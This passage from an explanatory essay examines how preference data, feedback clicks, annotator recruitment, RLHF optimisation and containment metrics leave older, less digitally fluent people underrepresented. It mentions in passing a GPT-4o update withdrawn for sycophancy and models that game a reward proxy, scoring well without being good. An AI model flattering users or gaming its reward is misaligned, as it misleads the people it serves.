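How soon the share might become proportional depends on how it grows. It tripled in 26 months. If it kept tripling at that rate, it would reach 14% in a little over three years, but if it kept adding 1.8 points every 26 months, it would take more than 13 years. The rise between March and September 2026 was slower than either, though those two figures come from different releases. OpenAI is trying to speed up the growth. Its *Helping older adults use AI in everyday life* announced free ChatGPT workshops, run with an AARP programme, for 1,000 older adults in ten American cities, which is a very small number compared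 with the gap.

### Who clicks thumbs up or thumbs down

A user's message to a chatbot shows what they wanted to know, but usually not whether the answer suited them. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are meant to show that, and developers can use them directly in training. In 2025 OpenAI added ChatGPT users' ratings to the reward signal for an update to its GPT-4o model, then withdrew the update within days because the model had become too flattering.

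Few users click thumbs up or thumbs down on a chatbot's answers, and those who do are not typical. Some are delighted, but more often something has gone wrong. As an invented example, suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, of which 600 satisfy the user and 400 don't. If 5% of the satisfied users click thumbs up and 20% of the dissatisfied ones click thumbs down, the company gets 30 thumbs up and 80 thumbs down. Its dashboard shows 27% approval, although 60% of the answers satisfied the user.

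No one can detect the mistake from the clicks alone. A much worse chatbot that satisfied only 27% of its users would produce the same 30 positive and 80 negative clicks if everyone were equally likely to click. Two counts are not enough to work out three unknowns (the chatbot's true quality and the rates at which satisfied and dissatisfied users click).

Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, simulated the problem at a larger scale using UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which OpenAI's GPT-4 had scored thousands of chatbot answers out of ten. They counted a score of 7 or more as satisfactory, a standard that 62.5% of the answers met. Then they hid the scores and generated artificial clicks, with dissatisfied users up to ten times as likely to respond as satisfied ones. A simple average of the clicks put quality at 26.2%, 36 points too low.

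Morandi and Viswanathan's best correction gave 54.8%. It sorts conversations by topic, estimates quality within each topic, and weights each topic by its share of all conversations rather than its share of the clicks. Weighting by topic was far from enough by itself. The method also needed two rough assumptions from outside the data: that about 7% of satisfied users click, and that dissatisfied users are about two and a half times as likely to click. Without such assumptions, the other statistical models they tried missed by 22 to 33 points.

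The corrected estimate was still uncertain, with a 95% interval from 37.6% to 72.0%. When the researchers removed the difference between satisfied and dissatisfied users, the correction made the estimate worse. The simple average was 2.5 points out, while the corrected one was 12.5 points out because it allowed for a bias that wasn't there. So a company needs a fairly good idea of how its users behave before it can correct for their behaviour. The experiment also used artificial clicks, and GPT-4's scores in place of real users' opinions.

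The method has a more basic problem with less fluent users because it groups data by topic rather than by person. It assumes that, within a topic, only satisfaction affects whether someone clicks. But a less fluent user may be dissatisfied and never notice the button, or not know what it does. If the correction assumes that unhappy people are the most likely to click, it will count most people who don't click as satisfied, including her. Reweighting topics also can't include someone like David, who wanted an appointment and never reached a chatbot.

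### Who the annotators are

Developers can choose their annotators, so a representative group should be easier to get, but early projects didn't consider age when choosing them. When OpenAI surveyed the annotators who had helped to train InstructGPT in 2022, 19 replied. About three-quarters of them were under 35, and none was 65 or over. OpenAssistant, an open project that relied on volunteers, had contributors with a median age of 26. These surveys are small and old, so they provide little evidence about who does the work today.

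Later research datasets have involved more people and more care. Anthropic's public dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness, also from 2022, had 115 annotators, 28 of whom made most of the comparisons. PRISM, a 2024 dataset about contested topics, had 1,500. Its makers selected 473 of them, in the United States and Britain, to match each country's population on age, gender and ethnicity.

It would matter less who the annotators were if people of all ages wanted the same answers. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, found some evidence that they don't. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for money, and asked each to rate five chatbot answers. After adjusting for gender, politics, ethnicity and country, they report that people aged 51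 to 60 found the answers 40.6% less helpful than people aged 18 to 30 did. (The figure comes from a regression on ratings from 1 to 5, so it probably refers to the odds of a higher rating, not to the rating itself.)

That is a large difference among people who are all comfortable enough online to do paid surveys. But every question in the study concerned gender, and the answers came from a small model without safety training, so the older participants may just have disliked that model's answers about gender. Age made no clear difference to ratings of the other four qualities, such as toxicity. Ali and colleagues then trained separate models on the ratings of men and women, liberals and conservatives, and Black and White participants, but not on the ratings of older and younger participants.

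### Community Alignment

Even the right annotators may not be able to show what they want if the answers they compare are all alike. Suppose a clinic's assistant drafts four answers to a question about changing an appointment, and all four explain how to do it in the app. If Cynthia were an annotator and picked the clearest one, the data would show which app instructions she preferred, but not that she wanted a phone number.

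Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, studied this problem at Meta, using values rather than apps. The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday requests from a set of 60, such as for travel tips or help with writing, and chose one of four answers to each. The researchers had prepared two answers that leaned towards opposite values and one that balanced them, and the fourth was the ordinary reply of Meta's Llama model.

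Most of the requests tested one of two scales that political scientists use to compare societies. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones, and the other from "survival", meaning economic and physical security, to self-expression. On the first scale, choosing the secular answer scored 1, the balanced one 0.5 and the traditional one 0. The second scale worked the same way. Averaged over many choices, most people scored near the middle, but in every country a substantial number clearly held each of the four combinations of values.

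The researchers then gave the same requests to 21 language models and had GPT-4o score the replies on the same scales. In English, almost all the replies were secular and self-expressive, while 59% of people preferred answers more traditional, or more concerned with security, than any of the models typically gave. This doesn't mean that 59% of people disliked the models' replies, since the researchers didn't ask them to rate those. The models' secular, self-expressive lean was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models moved the other way.

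This matters for training because developers usually get the answers annotators choose between by sampling the models themselves, independently and with some randomness. Averaged across the models, a set of four answers sampled this way included a survival-minded one 30% of the time and a traditional one only 15% of the time, so an annotator who wanted a traditional answer would seldom have had one to pick.

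Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy called negatively correlated sampling, in which candidates are generated together so that including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. They did this by asking a model for four responses that "represent diverse values". Of the resulting sets, 60% included a traditional answer and 53% included a survival-minded one.

They also tested whether this helps a model to learn. They generated candidate answers to questions from PRISM in different ways, had an AI judge pick whichever was closer to a given value, and trained two Llama models on the choices. When the candidates were independent draws, the trained models beat the originals at expressing that value only about as often as chance, even when the draws came from 21 different models. With negatively correlated candidates from a single model, the trained models won about 70% to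 90% of the time. The same AI judge made the choices and graded the results, so the experiment shows that training can teach a model a consistent preference when the candidates differ, but not how well it would work with the less consistent preferences of real people.

Broad values, such as where someone falls on a scale from traditional to secular-rational, are a poor guide to whether she would rather phone a clinic or use its app. A request for "diverse values" might produce four answers that differ in their attitudes to doctors but all recommend the app. A developer working for a clinic would need candidate answers that differ in how much they rely on technology, which Zhang and colleagues did not test.

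They used their method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 paid annotators in the same five countries. Two of its features would be useful for studying less fluent users. In 44% of the comparisons, annotators explained their choice in their own words, giving reasons that a comparison alone leaves out. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see where they disagreed.

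Zhang and colleagues hired annotators through a data-labelling platform at $28 to $90 an hour. They aimed to match the people who use generative AI in each country, not the whole population, so their plan excluded the least fluent from the start. They still missed their recruitment targets. Annotators over 55 had significant difficulty with the annotation tool and needed live help by video call, and their work was often late or incomplete. The researchers recruited a second wave of annotators from underrepresented groups, then selected subsets that were better balanced by age, gender and ethnicity.

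| Country | Aged 55+, all annotators | Aged 55+, balanced subset |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 7.8% | 8.0% |
| France | 7.7% | 17.3% |
| India | 4.2% | 5.9% |
| Italy | 8.9% | 16.2% |
| United States | 12.2% | 18.0% |

The French share of older annotators more than doubles, but their number stays the same: 7.7% of the original 505 annotators and 17.3% of the 225 in the balanced subset both come to 39 people. The selection seems to have kept everyone over 55 and dropped 280 of the others. The Italian figures follow the same pattern, with 47 older annotators before and after. In the United States, well over a third of adults are 55 or older, but even the balanced subset has only about half that share.

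Those 39 people in France also had to be able to use the tool and know enough English to follow the instructions, which the project gave only in English. Someone who gave up halfway through the video call would have contributed little or nothing. Annotation itself required digital fluency, and money and good intentions did not change that. YouGov's survey of 15,000 people matched each country on age and education, which should have made it more representative, but YouGov works mainly through online panels, so it too would have missed most people who never go online.

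### What the companies do not disclose

Meta published Community Alignment's shortcomings, so researchers can examine them. For the most widely used models, the leading companies don't appear to publish their annotators' ages, how they recruited them, or how many dropped out because they found the software too hard. OpenAI's Signals gives the ages of people who send messages but not of those who rate responses with a thumbs up or down. Anthropic's public dataset doesn't identify which annotator made each comparison, so outsiders can't check whether older annotators chose differently.

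Outsiders also don't know how much each source of feedback counts in training a given model. Feedback can come from other models as well as from annotators and users. In UltraFeedback, for example, GPT-4 supplied the scores. If a company relies mostly on paid annotators, the ratio of 0.19 for ChatGPT messages is weak evidence of older people's influence on its model. If it relies heavily on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, older people's influence could be even smaller than that ratio suggests, because they would have to use the chatbot and then click a rating.

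Ziems and colleagues point out that the people who label the data often don't decide which values to favour, because a project manager or client does. A full list of annotators' ages therefore wouldn't fully show whose preferences the data reflects. If the manager or client instructs annotators to prefer the quickest route to a finished task, an 80-year-old who follows the instructions will choose the app.

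## What the learning algorithm does with a small group's preferences

Suppose a clinic recruits annotators of every level of digital fluency and doesn't tell them which kind of answer to favour. They compare two answers to a patient who wants to change an appointment. Answer A sends the patient to an app, and answer B offers a phone call. In this invented example, 70% of fluent annotators prefer A, but only 10% of less fluent ones do.

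Less fluent people are 23% of the clinic's patients but at first only 7% of its annotators, a representation ratio of about 0.3. The share of all choices that favour A is then:

(0.93 × 70%) + (0.07 × 10%) = 65.8%

The clinic notices the imbalance and recruits until less fluent people are 23% of its annotators too:

(0.77 × 70%) + (0.23 × 10%) = 56.2%

A still wins, so the reward model still gives it the higher score. Each extra percentage point of less fluent annotators lowers A's share by only 0.6 points, and the two answers would tie only if less fluent people made up a third of all annotators. Better sampling alone may therefore not change which answer scores higher.

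If only 60% of fluent annotators had preferred A, the same recruitment would have cut A's share from 56.5% to 48.5%, and B would have won.

### How a narrow majority becomes a near-certainty

An assistant trained on these choices may well suggest the app far more often than the roughly 56% of the time one might expect, because of how the last step of RLHF uses the scores.

A reward model is at best a proxy for what people want, as Lambert points out, and optimising a language model too hard for that proxy can produce answers that score well without being good. Developers therefore penalise the model for moving away from its reference model, the version that existed before this stage of training. Training adjusts the model's answer probabilities to maximise the average score minus β times the distance from the reference model. This distance is usually measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence,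 which is zero when both models give every answer the same probability. The smaller β is, the smaller the penalty for moving a given distance.

For any one question, the best trade-off has an exact formula:

π(a) ∝ π_ref(a) × exp(r(a) / β)

Here π(a) is the probability that the trained assistant gives answer *a*, π_ref(a) is the reference model's probability of giving it, r(a) is the reward model's score, and ∝ means "is proportional to". Dividing the formula for A by the formula for B gives the odds between them:

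π(A) / π(B) = [π_ref(A) / π_ref(B)] × exp((r(A) − r(B)) / β)

For the Bradley–Terry model to fit a 56.2% majority for answer A, the two answers' scores must differ by ln(0.562/0.438), or about 0.25. If the reference model gives the two answers equally often and β is 0.1, the odds of the assistant giving A become exp(2.5), or about 12 to 1, so it gives A about 92% of the time.

The score gap is the logarithm of the annotators' odds, so dividing it by 0.1 and taking the exponential raises those odds to the tenth power. Odds of 1.28 to 1 among the annotators become odds of 12 to 1 in the assistant.

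| Less fluent share of annotators | Choices favouring A | Score gap, A minus B | How often the assistant gives A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 65.8% | 0.65 | 99.9% |
| 23% | 56.2% | 0.25 | 92% |
| 30% | 52.0% | 0.08 | 69% |
| 40% | 46.0% | −0.16 | 17% |

Raising the share of less fluent annotators from 7% to 23% makes a difference that few patients would notice. But raising it from 30% to 40% would change the assistant completely, and the fluent majority would then mostly get answers they didn't want.

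The result depends on β. At β = 1 the assistant would reproduce the annotators' split and give A 56.2% of the time. That would hardly be satisfactory either, because patients would get the app or the phone number more or less at random. The reference model's initial behavior matters less than one might hope. If it had offered the phone call three times in four, the assistant would still suggest the app about 80% of the time after training with β = 0.1.

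In real training, one model learns from a huge number of questions at once, the reward model's scores are only estimates, and developers usually stop before reaching the exact optimum. The 92% therefore illustrates the direction and possible size of the effect, but is not a forecast for any product.

There is some evidence of similar sharpening in a real model. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, put questions from American opinion polls to nine language models. One of them, OpenAI's text-davinci-003, had been trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. On most questions it put more than 99% of its probability on a single option, even where the public was divided. Its answers expressed approval of Joe Biden more than 99% of the time, making them more uniform than those of Democrats. Santurkar and colleagues attribute this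 to the training method, but they compared finished models and did not vary β or any other part of the training.

### Pressing the wrong button

In the example so far, everyone's choice is recorded correctly. But the older annotators on Meta's Community Alignment project struggled with the software, and people who do will sometimes press the wrong button.

Suppose less fluent annotators do so 20% of the time. Of the 10% who prefer A, four-fifths record it correctly, and a fifth of the 90% who prefer B record A by mistake:

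(0.10 × 0.80) + (0.90 × 0.20) = 26%

A reward model fitted to this group alone would now estimate a gap of about 1.05 in favour of B, when the true gap is about 2.20. The dataset therefore understates less fluent annotators' opposition to the app by about half.

When less fluent people make up 23% of annotators, the mistakes also raise A's share of the pooled choices from 56.2% to 59.9%, and the assistant gives A about 98% of the time instead of 92%. For B to tie with A, less fluent people would have to make up about 45% of annotators, compared with a third without the mistakes.

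Errors would do less damage if everyone pressed the wrong button equally often. With a 20% error rate for all, A's share would fall to 53.7%, closer to an even split but still a majority. Errors made mainly by one group are worse because some of that group's votes go to the other side. A developer who knows only the average error rate can't tell whether errors are spread evenly or concentrated in one group.

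Removing careless annotators can reduce the influence of less fluent people even further. A common check is to repeat some questions and look for people who contradict themselves. An annotator with a firm preference and a 20% error rate will contradict herself on a repeated question 32% of the time (right then wrong, or wrong then right). If the clinic repeats five questions and drops anyone who contradicts herself even once, only about 15% of the less fluent annotators will remain. If the fluent ones make no mistakes, they all stay, so less fluent people fall from 23% of annotators to about 4%, and A's share rises to 68%, higher than before the clinic's recruitment drive.

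A gentler filter would do less harm, but one that keeps only annotators who agree with the majority or the researchers could do more, because it would also remove less fluent people who chose the answer they intended. OpenAI screened annotators for InstructGPT partly this way.

Misreading can also begin in the reward model itself, when people write in a way it handles badly. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) took 1,843 prompts from a standard test of reward models, each with a better and a worse answer, and translated them into African American Language using rules that speakers had checked. After the translation, the 17 reward models tested scored the better answer higher 4 percentage points less often on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. For the question "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?", one model had rightly given a refusal the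 higher score. When the translation dropped the verb and the possessive ending, the model gave the higher score to an answer that disclosed the number.

Mire and colleagues did not study age or digital fluency, and rule-based translations can sound unnatural. But their method would be easy to apply to questions written by people who rarely type, who may explain at length, misspell words, or not know the name of what they need.

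### Answers that may not be preferences

Filtering out contradictory answers may discard firm preferences, but some of those answers may reflect no preference at all. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that developers have worked hard on combining annotators' answers without first checking that the answers mean anything. They draw on sixty years of survey research, which has found that people will answer questions they have no opinion about, often to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

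To look for the same behaviour in two datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms, the researchers found pairs of very similar items that the same person had scored out of 100. In PRISM, 20% of these pairs had scores at least 15 points apart. In PluriHarms, where annotators judged how harmful a request was, 36% did. These gaps didn't come only from a few careless people, since the typical PRISM annotator with such pairs contradicted themselves on more than half of them.

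One person scored the same exchange, in which a user says hello and the chatbot offers to help, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another rated two requests for help with sabotaging a nuclear reactor that differed only in wording, and gave one a harm score of 100 and the other a score of 0.

Ghafouri and colleagues sorted 44 cases from PRISM in which someone gave identical content different scores. They judged that 57% reflected no real opinion, usually because there was nothing to have an opinion about. Another 32% looked like opinions made up on the spot, and 9% looked like mistakes in doing the task. These percentages cover only the inconsistent cases, and they depend on how the researchers read each one.

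Removing inconsistent annotators from PluriHarms reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of requests. The more consistent half of the annotators gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average than the less consistent half. Guessing could partly explain this gap, since guesses pull an average towards the middle of the scale, but the less consistent half may also have had a more permissive view that they expressed unreliably. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering produces a better reward model.

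They also found that age and other personal traits explained little or none of the inconsistency, which counts against the worry that a consistency filter would mainly remove older people. The finding is weaker evidence about less digitally fluent people, because anyone who couldn't manage an online rating task would be missing from the data.

For the clinic, the two dangers call for opposite responses. If a less fluent annotator presses A and then B because the buttons confuse her, dropping her answers discards a strong preference. If she does so because she has never thought about how she would change an appointment, keeping her answers adds noise, and counting that noise as support for an app would also be wrong. Repeating the question on the same screen can't distinguish between these causes. Asking her again by phone might, because if her answers become consistent, the screen was causing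 the inconsistency.

Ghafouri and colleagues' scheme allows for this. For mistakes in carrying out the task, they recommend either fixing the task or screening the annotators. Of these, only fixing the task would keep less fluent people in the data. They also note that annotators can understand a word such as "helpful" differently and each apply their own meaning reliably, which no consistency check can detect. A fluent annotator may think it means the quickest solution, while a less fluent one may think it means something she could do by herself.

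### Adding a third answer

With only two answers, standard preference learning follows the majority. *Distributional Preference Learning*, by Anand Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, proves that with three or more answers, the scores follow the Borda count, or how often each answer beats the others on average.

The algorithm adjusts each answer's score until the formula's predicted number of wins for that answer matches the actual number. If every pair of answers is equally likely to be compared, an answer with more total wins must end up with a higher score, regardless of whose choices produced those wins.

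Suppose the clinic adds answer C, which gives both the app instructions and the phone number. Everyone who prefers A to B puts C in between. Fluent annotators who prefer B to A like C best of all, because they enjoy having the choice. Less fluent annotators who prefer B put C second, because they have to read past the instructions to find the number. With less fluent people at 23% of annotators, the results are:

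| | Beats A | Beats B | Beats C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (app) | – | 56.2% | 56.2% | 56.2% |
| B (phone) | 43.8% | – | 20.7% | 32.3% |
| C (both) | 43.8% | 79.3% | – | 61.6% |

C gets the highest score even though a majority prefers A to C. This helps less fluent patients, who would get a phone number despite being in the minority. But C wins only because the annotators also compared it with B, which it beats by a wide margin. If they had compared only A and C, A would have won by 56.2% to 43.8%. The choice of which answers to show annotators can therefore decide the outcome even when nobody's preferences change, and C can't win if the clinic's model never drafts anything like it.

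The Borda count also gives people a reason to misreport their preferences. If 20 in every 100 annotators, all of whom like A best, pretended to like C least, A would come first. Ordinary annotators probably wouldn't think of this, but an organised group might.

A more serious problem for less fluent users is that the count does not directly measure how much anyone cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate this with a company whose chatbot advises American students applying to college. The company asks its customers whether they want to see information about Pell Grants, which help students from poor families. Most are well off and would rather see something else, so the chatbot learns to leave the grants out. Most students gain slightly, but those who needed the money may never hear of it.

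Similarly, suppose that in the clinic example getting one's preferred answer is worth 1 point to most people, but 10 points to a less fluent person who prefers the phone call, because without it she can't change her appointment. Even if less fluent people are only 7% of annotators, B, the phone call, is worth 91 points per 100 people and A is worth 66, although annotators choose A nearly two-thirds of the time.

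No improvement to the algorithm can recover those 10 points from comparisons alone. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that any method of turning comparisons into scores, even with unlimited comparisons, will sometimes rank answers differently from their average value to people, because different sets of values can produce the same choices. In their simulation, some options were worth double to half of the simulated people and nothing to the other half. These options had the highest average value, but the learned scores followed the Borda count, which puts these options near the middle.

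They also proved that standard preference learning ranks answers by their average value if the hidden differences between people affect every answer in the same way, like random noise. That condition might roughly hold for small differences in taste, such as how formal a reply should be. It doesn't hold for the clinic, where one difference between people matters enormously for one answer.

Giving more weight to people who feel strongly would also give more influence to fanatics. The theorem doesn't settle the moral question of whether a few people's serious loss ought to outweigh many people's small convenience.

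### Do the finished models favour the young?

If the clinic example resembles what happens in practice, finished models should give answers closer to the views of the people who dominate the data. Researchers have tested this mainly by giving models survey questions and comparing their answers with those of different age groups.

Santurkar and colleagues used 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 American polls. For each question, they compared the probability a model gave each option with the proportion of people who chose it. Their score depends on how far apart the answers are on the scale, and a score of 1 is a perfect match. If everyone in a group answers "a great deal" on a four-point question and the model always answers "a fair amount", the model is off by one step out of a possible three and scores 0.67.

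"Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?" lists people aged 65 or over among the groups that all nine models it tested represented poorly, and notes that almost none of InstructGPT's annotators were that old. But four of the nine models had learned only from internet text, without feedback from annotators, so a shortage of older annotators can't be the whole explanation. Older people probably also write less of the text that models learn from.

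The differences between younger age groups were tiny. OpenAI's original davinci model, for example, scored 0.795 for people aged 18 to 29 and 0.785 for those aged 50 to 64. Politics made a bigger difference after training on human feedback, with text-davinci-003 scoring 0.721 for liberals and 0.661 for very conservative people.

The next year, Liu, Maturi and colleagues (2024) looked specifically at age in *The Generation Gap*. They took questions from the World Values Survey, a survey of about 94,000 people around the world, and put them to six models, including the one then behind ChatGPT. They worded each question in eight ways and averaged the answers. Then they ranked six age groups by how close their values were to the model's on each of 13 subjects, such as religion and trust. The models' values were generally closer to those of younger Americans than older ones.

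The pattern did not hold for questions about happiness and well-being, and it was less evident when Liu and colleagues compared the models with people in Ethiopia and Nigeria. Their measure uses only the order of the age groups, not the distances between them, so a large gap and a trivial one would give the same result. On some questions the models were far from people of every age.

Telling a model to answer as someone of a certain age brought no improvement in eight of the 13 areas. It did help with a question about how often people get their news from the radio, where the model correctly gave higher figures for older people. Liu and colleagues warn against relying on such averages, because plenty of older people use social media. For example, an assistant that assumed every 85-year-old wanted a phone number would annoy Trevor and Maureen.

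These models are now historical, and few later tests repeat the comparison by age. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) reran Santurkar and colleagues' test on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, released in 2025, but grouped people by politics. The model scored 0.709 for Democrats and 0.662 for Republicans, so a political lean persisted in a much later model. The test doesn't show whether an age lean persisted too.

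In *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision*, Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues (2025) asked 15 models to predict how different groups had answered surveys. On American poll questions, where a score of 100 means a perfect match, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 averaged 91.9 when the prompt named the group and 91.7 when it didn't. Naming the group often didn't improve the predictions with other models and surveys either.

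Kambhatla and colleagues also warn that success in predicting people's views varied from group to group, so the average could be high despite a gap between young and old. Comparing the predictions by age would help show whether models predict older people's views poorly, or predict them well but still give the answers the majority prefers.

The clinic's problem would first appear in the reward model. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) tested seven publicly available reward models on poll questions, treating their scores for the possible answers as opinions. The seven tended to put the four age groups in a similar order, with a rank correlation of 0.80, where 1 would mean exactly the same order. That suggests a shared tendency, but it doesn't show that older people came last or that the gaps were large. The reward models best matched people from the American South with less formal education,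 whereas Santurkar and colleagues had found that OpenAI's finished models were closest to educated, well-off liberals. So the groups that one model matches best are a poor guide to the groups that another will match best.

Telling a reward model about someone's background barely changed its scores, so a clinic might not be able to correct its reward model by adding "the patient is 80" to the prompt.

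On other tests, age bias is weak or absent, or favours older people. Elle used a set of questions designed to reveal stereotypes and found that one reward model chose the right answer 45.6% of the time when the question was about old people and 46.2% when it was about others. *BiasLab* (2026) asked ten models whether organisations benefit more from hiring younger or older workers. Nine favoured older workers, but the preference was weaker than on any other topic in the study. Mistral Large, for example, disagreed with the claim that older workers are better, but disagreed more strongly with the claim that younger workers are.

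When models write persuasive messages for different audiences, age again has no consistent effect. In *Who Gets Which Message?* (2026), GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 were most directive towards people aged 45 to 64, while a Mistral model was most directive towards older people.

An average can hide biases that cancel out. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) reports that leading reward models give lower scores to racial and religious stereotypes but higher scores to gender and occupational ones, so a single overall score makes them look neutral. The same could happen with age if a model favoured older workers but ignored older patients.

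Some researchers doubt that survey questions measure a model's opinions at all. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of the field, cites evidence that some models choose answers mostly by their position in the list, and that their political answers can become statistically random after correcting for this. Santurkar and colleagues shuffled the options and found that their results held, but they say it is an open question whether multiple-choice answers predict what a model will write in an ordinary conversation.

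Even a perfect survey test wouldn't answer the clinic's question, because the poll questions are mostly about politics, religion, family and society. A few cover technology, such as how often digital assistants respond accurately to commands, but that doesn't show whether someone can change an appointment in an app. Whether a model's answers match Cynthia's views on religion, crime and the state of the economy also doesn't show whether it would send her to an app she can't use or give her the phone number. To find that out, researchers would have to ask models ordinary questions about appointments, bank accounts and benefits, and count how often the answers include an offline option.

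## How automated services are measured, and who is missing from the figures

Counting the offline options in an assistant's test answers would show what it tends to tell people. Once the assistant is in service, its owner can also see how real conversations end, and most owners use that information to keep adjusting it. They run A/B tests, in which they choose a number to represent success, show different versions to randomly chosen users, and keep the version that scores best.

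*Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues, 2026) describes a support chat at the company T-Tech that answers questions about a scheme rewarding customers for inviting friends. T-Tech wanted to raise the share of conversations closed without a human operator. Over nine days, it randomly assigned 19,118 customers to five versions of the chat. The old scripted bot closed 63.3% of conversations, and an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 closed 85.2%. T-Tech wanted a model it could run in-house, so it chose the best of three it had trained, which closed 84.4%. In a second test, on about 35,000 conversations, that version closed 80.8% against the old bot's 63.3%, and T-Tech kept it.

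One of the losing versions followed human operators' standard answers more closely. An AI judge preferred that version's replies to the winner's in about three-quarters of comparisons, excluding ties, but the version closed only 78.6% of conversations. The winner was chosen on the live result rather than the judge's preferences, so the choice depends heavily on what the live figure measures.

### When giving up counts as success

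T-Tech's measure is a form of what the customer-service industry calls the containment rate, the share of contacts that end without the customer reaching a human. Two sellers of customer-support software differ on whether this includes customers who give up. Lorikeet's glossary entry *Containment Rate* counts customers who gave up in frustration as contained, along with those who found an answer, while Auralis' *Containment rate* excludes abandoned conversations.

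Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company moves the "speak to someone" option from the first menu to the fourth. Out of every 100 contacts:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant solves the problem | 60 | 60 |
| Customer reaches a person | 30 | 10 |
| Customer gives up | 10 | 30 |
| Containment, counting those who give up | 70% | 90% |
| Containment, excluding those who give up | 60% | 60% |

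The assistant is no better than before, and 20 more people leave without help. Yet by Lorikeet's definition, the company has cut its failures by two-thirds. It may well keep the change if it has no legal duty to offer human help. Auralis' definition avoids this mistake but is harder to apply, because software often can't detect whether a person who closed the window had found what they needed.

The metric can also change what an assistant recommends. Suppose a clinic counts a conversation as contained if the patient doesn't speak to staff that day. When the assistant gives out the phone number, some patients ring, which lowers the containment rate. A version that mentions only the app would therefore do better in an A/B test on that metric, even if the reward model had scored answers with and without the phone number equally.

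Stoianov and colleagues point out that closing a conversation doesn't necessarily resolve the customer's problem, so they also measured repeat contacts and errors. The share of customers who made contact again within 48 hours fell from 34.1% to 28.9%. Assessors who didn't know which version they were reading found at least one error in 9.3% of the new agent's conversations, compared with 25.9% of the old bot's. The new agent is probably better, but a customer who gives up doesn't make contact again, and the assessors judged conversations without asking customers how things turned out. When T-Tech did ask customers, average satisfaction was slightly lower with the new agent, though the difference could easily be due to chance. Only 8.8% responded, and they may be as untypical as people who click thumbs up or down.

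The published results don't compare groups of customers, so an overall improvement could hide a loss for some. Suppose 90 of every 100 customers are digitally fluent, and a new version of the service raises their success rate from 80% to 88% but lowers the others' rate from 50% to 30%. The overall rate still rises from 77% to 82.2%.

### Who is in the test

Occasional users are less likely to be in an A/B test at all. Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *On Heavy-user Bias in A/B Testing*, imagine a website with 200 users. Half visit every day, and the other half have a 50% chance of visiting on any given day. A one-day test would include about 150 people, and two-thirds of them would be daily visitors. In general, a person who visits with probability p each day has this chance of appearing in a test that lasts k days:

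1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

T-Tech's second test lasted eight days. Someone who uses a service about once a month (a 1 in 30 chance on any given day) would have only a 24% chance of appearing in a test of that length.

Wang and colleagues showed that doubling the length of the test only about halves the bias. They also proposed a correction that estimates the bias from how much the result changes when they leave out one day at a time. In one simulation it removed about nine-tenths of the bias. But someone who never goes online has a p of zero, so she won't appear in the test however long it runs, and the correction can't include her either.

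### The Social Security phone line

Figures for telephone services have similar gaps. In 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren questioned the waiting times published by the US Social Security Administration, which pays retirement and disability benefits. Its commissioner, Frank Bisignano, agreed to an independent review. That review, the SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Social Security Administration's Telephone Metrics* (2025), audited the agency's national number for the year to September 2025.

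The auditors recalculated the agency's monthly figures and found that they were accurate and that the service had improved. The agency served 68 million callers, 65% more than in the previous year, and its reported average wait fell from 30 minutes in January to 7 in September. The auditors attributed the improvement to staffing changes and a new phone system with far more capacity. From July, about 1,000 local office employees a day helped to answer the national number.

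The 65% figure may be somewhat too high. The auditors did not check the previous year's figures, and until April 2025 the agency counted each automated response rather than each call, so a caller who asked about two things could be counted twice. Even so, the number of callers served clearly rose.

Most of the increase came from automation, which handled almost 2.9 million calls a month, up from about 300,000. Callers can use a menu to check a claim or request a form, and a chatbot answers 74 common questions. The agency received about 94 million calls in the year.

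| What happened to the call | Calls | Share | In the reported average wait? | Post-call survey available? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automation handled it | 35 million | 37% | No | No |
| An employee handled it | 33 million | 35% | Yes, but most callbacks count as zero | Yes |
| Abandoned | 23 million | 25% | No | No |
| Busy signal | 3 million | 3% | No | No |

When the expected wait is over five minutes, the agency offers to call people back. It counts anyone who accepts the first offer as having waited zero minutes, which lowered the average for September to 7 minutes. People who stayed in the queue until someone answered waited 19 minutes on average, and those who chose a callback waited 62.

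Over the whole year, callbacks made up about 72% of the calls that employees handled. If that was also true in September, the average time between asking for a person and speaking to one was:

(0.28 × 19) + (0.72 × 62) ≈ 50 minutes

That number makes the service sound worse than it was, because waiting at home for the phone to ring is much less trouble than staying on hold. The Social Security Administration's 7 minutes is a reasonable measure of time on hold. But in its press release about the audit, *Inspector General Report Confirms Significant Customer Service Improvements at Social Security* (2025), the agency called it the "average wait time", which most people would take to include callbacks.

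The auditors counted about 25 million calls that ended without service, and none of the waiting figures includes them. In September, callers who abandoned the queue had waited 22 minutes on average, longer than those who got through. Some calls recorded as "abandoned" were callbacks that the agency cancelled because staff had not returned them by the end of the day, rather than moving them to the next day. The 25 million figure counts calls rather than people, so someone who got through on the fifth attempt would account for four of them.

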